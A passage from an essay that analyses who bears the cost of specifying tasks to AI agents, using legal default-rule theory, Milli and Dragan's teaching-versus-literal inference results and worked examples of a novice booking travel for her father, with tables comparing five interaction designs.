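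When it is unclear which kind of omission is involved, as it often is, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) suggests that the cost should fall on whoever can most cheaply get the other side to act. That again favours charging the developer, which can prompt all its customers with one change to the software, while a single customer can do little to change it.

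Calabresi and Melamed also distinguish two ways to protect what belongs to someone. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must first get the owner's consent. Under a liability rule, they may take it without consent but must pay a price that a court or other official body sets. A permission prompt works like a property rule for each action. If an agent books without asking and its company refunds mistakes, the arrangement works more like a liability rule. If one booking in 400 goes wrong and each mistake costs €200, the company could cover its refunds by adding 50 cents to the price of every booking.

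A refund spares the novice from reading prompts, but somebody else decides what her loss was worth. The money would go to her, although her father did the walking. Customers who know they will get their money back also have less reason to say what they need.

### Making the better-informed side speak

Contract lawyers have a more direct way to deal with omissions. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that a court should sometimes fill a gap with a term the parties would not have wanted, so that the better-informed party has to speak up to avoid it. Their central example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case in which a carrier was late delivering a broken mill shaft for replacement and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because nobody had told the carrier that the mill would stop without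 the shaft. Under this rule, a customer with an unusual amount at stake has a reason to disclose it, and the carrier can then charge more or take extra care.

A penalty can draw out information only from someone who knows about the penalty. Applied simply, the rule would require the novice to disclose her father's condition or accept the consequences, but she didn't know that the agent ignored walking unless somebody mentioned it. The developer knew more than she did about the agent, though less about her father. The miller, by contrast, knew he was hiring a carrier and could have asked about its terms.

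The developer should therefore have to speak first, for example by saying "I haven't checked how far you'll need to walk." If it didn't, it would bear the loss from the mistake. If it did and the daughter still said nothing, the loss could reasonably fall on her. This works only if she notices the statement, so a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

Some gaps in a contract have no efficient answer because filling them only decides who gets the money. For these gaps, *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar, 2009) proposes the term that favours the party with more bargaining power, since the two would have agreed to it. The weaker party will plausibly end up paying for an agent's extra tokens too. A novice has almost no bargaining power against a company with millions of customers, so under this rule she would pay.

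### Teaching and inferring

The novice could learn to give better instructions, or the agent could get better at working out what she means. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) study what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is "literal", simply doing what she wants, or "pedagogic", choosing actions that will teach the robot what she wants.

Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and starts by thinking both answers equally likely. It sees someone take the pavement. A literal person who is free to use either would take the pavement half the time, so the robot should now put the chance that grass is forbidden at two-thirds. A teacher who wanted to show that grass was fine would always have walked on it. A robot that assumes it is watching a teacher therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is far too strong a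 conclusion if the person was just walking home.

Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and the teaching person, and let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that expect each of them. U is how well a pair does together. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality takes one step to prove. The first holds because R₁ is by definition the best robot for a teacher. The second holds because a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because R₀ is the best robot for a literal person. So assuming that someone is teaching when they aren't is never better, and usually worse, than taking a teacher literally.

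They tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some people played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch. The robots had to infer which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could be chance. Only 70% of those people fitted the teaching model better than the literal model. Correcting for this explained only part of the result, which suggests that people also depart from the model in ways nobody had identified.

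An agent makes the riskier assumption when it treats silence as information. Suppose that one booking in ten includes someone who can't walk far. If users always mentioned it, silence would mean that walking was no problem, and the agent would have no reason to ask. If novices mention it only 40% of the time, the chance after silence is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) ≈ 6%

A ten-second question before a nonrefundable travel purchase may be justified even if it delays experts who don't need it, because a novice who isn't asked may lose the trip.

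Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier to teach. The best human-robot pair in their ranking includes a person who teaches, but they score pairs on performance and leave out the effort of teaching. Teachers in the experiment often did extra work by visiting several safe colours or looping over the same safe tiles. A system that depends on good teaching could therefore score well while leaving most of the work to its users.

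A similar choice arises when an agent makes predictions. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares building a user's preferences into a system's training with training it only to predict, then applying the preferences afterwards. Suppose a safer connection costs €60 more and a missed one would cost the daughter €400. She should pay for the safer one if the chance of missing the other is above

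60 / 400 = 15%

Someone who would lose only €120 should wait until the chance reaches 50%. The same accurate forecast serves both this person and someone with more to lose. Gans shows that, under certain conditions, training a system on one person's costs makes it blur distinctions that another person needs, and nobody can recover them later. He therefore favours leaving preferences to the user's decision, except for people who find it hard to use the forecast. A novice who sees "20% chance of missing the connection" still has to work out her threshold, and she may be better off with a recommendation that already takes it into account.

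### A low total or equal shares

Most of these principles aim to keep the total cost low, which can leave a few people with most of the work. Suppose that an agent has 90 experienced users and 10 novices:

| Design | Each experienced user | Each novice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes detailed instructions | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 290 minutes |
| The agent asks everyone the same questions | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 410 minutes |
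| The agent asks only when a request is incomplete | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 150 minutes |

Switching everyone from instructions to questions saves each novice 15 minutes and adds three minutes for each experienced user. Novices save 150 minutes in total and experienced users spend 270 more, so the overall time rises by 120 minutes. The instructions are therefore more efficient, but the questions divide the time more equally. Someone who chooses the questions is treating a novice's minute as worth at least 1.8 times an experienced user's.

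Measuring time in money would make novices' time count for less. If experienced users earn €60 an hour and novices earn €15, the instructions cost €140 in time and the questions cost €372.50. The questions are then 2.7 times as expensive as the instructions, though they take only 1.4 times as many minutes. Calabresi and Melamed warn that what counts as efficient depends on how wealth is already distributed, and they treat distribution as a separate ground for deciding who is entitled to what. They observe that a society which gives everyone the same income and the right to make noise has still made noise lovers richer than a hermit who wants silence. A default likewise gives a small advantage to everyone it suits. LaCroix argues that a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly while serving one group's goals to another's detriment.

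Equality alone is a poor goal, since a developer could achieve it by making everybody spend 20 minutes making themselves understood. It might be better to limit what any one user has to do, then minimize the total within that limit. Calabresi and Melamed describe goods, such as education, that a society wants everyone to have in some minimum amount. Being understood by a benefits office's chatbot could reasonably be one of them. Checking whether the limit is met requires a measure that includes people who gave up, as the social burden measure does.

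The third design eases the conflict, because it has by far the lowest total and takes each novice only a minute longer than asking everyone the same questions. But it works only if the agent detects incomplete requests, and agents often fail to. If it misses half of the novices and they spend 20 minutes each, the total is 220 minutes. That is still the lowest of the three, so a developer that looked only at the average would see an improvement, even though five novices are as badly off as they were with the instructions.

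### Five designs compared

In the table below, P marks claims based on evidence from people or real use, S marks claims based on evidence from simulations or automated tests, and I marks inferences.

| Design | Learning | Compliance | Psychological cost | Computation | Risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | Users, especially novices (P) | Users write and rewrite (P) | Users, when the system misreads them (I) | Whoever buys the tokens, when the agent has to search for context (S) | Users and people affected, because work that breaks an unstated rule looks finished (S) |
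| Step approval | Users have to understand each action (I) | Users, at every prompt (P) | Users, through fatigue (P) and blame (I) | Very little (I) | Users, who approve most dangerous commands in a test (P) |
| Plan review | Users, but with less technical detail (I) | Users read one plan per task (I) | Users, but with fewer interruptions (I) | Whoever buys the tokens for the plan (I) | Users, if the agent departs from the plan (I) |
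| System-led questions | Developers have to find out what to ask (I) | Users answer (P) | Users, who may have to disclose private facts (I) | Whoever buys the tokens for choosing questions (S) | Users, who read the result less carefully (P) |
| Proxies | Users have to discover what the proxy assumed (I) | Users give a short description (P) | Users lose some control (I) | Whoever runs the proxy (S) | Users, who may not notice a poor result (P) |

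The entries for psychological costs are almost all inferred, as is the whole row for plan review. In every design, users do some of the compliance work, and either they or the people affected bear the risk of error. A better interface can make errors rarer, but only a refund or a legal rule can make someone else pay for them.

### Effort worth keeping

Some of this work may be good for the person who does it. If people form preferences during an interaction, as *Constructive Alignment* argues, an agent that removes the interaction may also remove the chance to form them. The daughter might not know what an hour's sleep is worth to her until she compares a 6 am flight with a later one that costs €40 more.

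Effort early on can also make later communication easier. The students with the abstract figures worked hard in the first round and had a shared name for most figures by the last. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier research in which people shortened their descriptions less when they were talking to a tape recorder, which couldn't respond. Users would lose much of this benefit with an agent that neither responds to their explanations nor remembers them.

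People also need some understanding to stay in control. In Dewatripont and Tirole's terms, a person can approve a decision without understanding it but has to understand it to carry it out. The daughter does both. She approves the booking on her phone, and if the first flight is late, she will have to find the other terminal in Madrid with her father.

A society may want to stop people from giving up certain decisions. Calabresi and Melamed call an entitlement inalienable if the law forbids its sale even between a willing buyer and seller. A designer could similarly require users to approve every large, irreversible payment and offer no setting to turn this off. That would protect novices who don't yet know what they are giving up, but it would also overrule experts who understand the choice and want to give up approval anyway.

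This argument could excuse bad design. A company could describe any tedious form as a chance to reflect, and novices would have to do the most work. One way to tell useful effort from waste is to ask whether the user would still gain from it if the agent already had the answer. She would still gain from comparing the two flights, because she learns something about herself, but not from typing in her father's needs for the third time.

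Thinking more about a choice doesn't always improve it, either, as the women who explained their taste in posters found. Researchers could test the argument by giving some travellers a finished booking and having others compare three options first. A month after the trip, they could ask both groups whether they would choose the same flight again.
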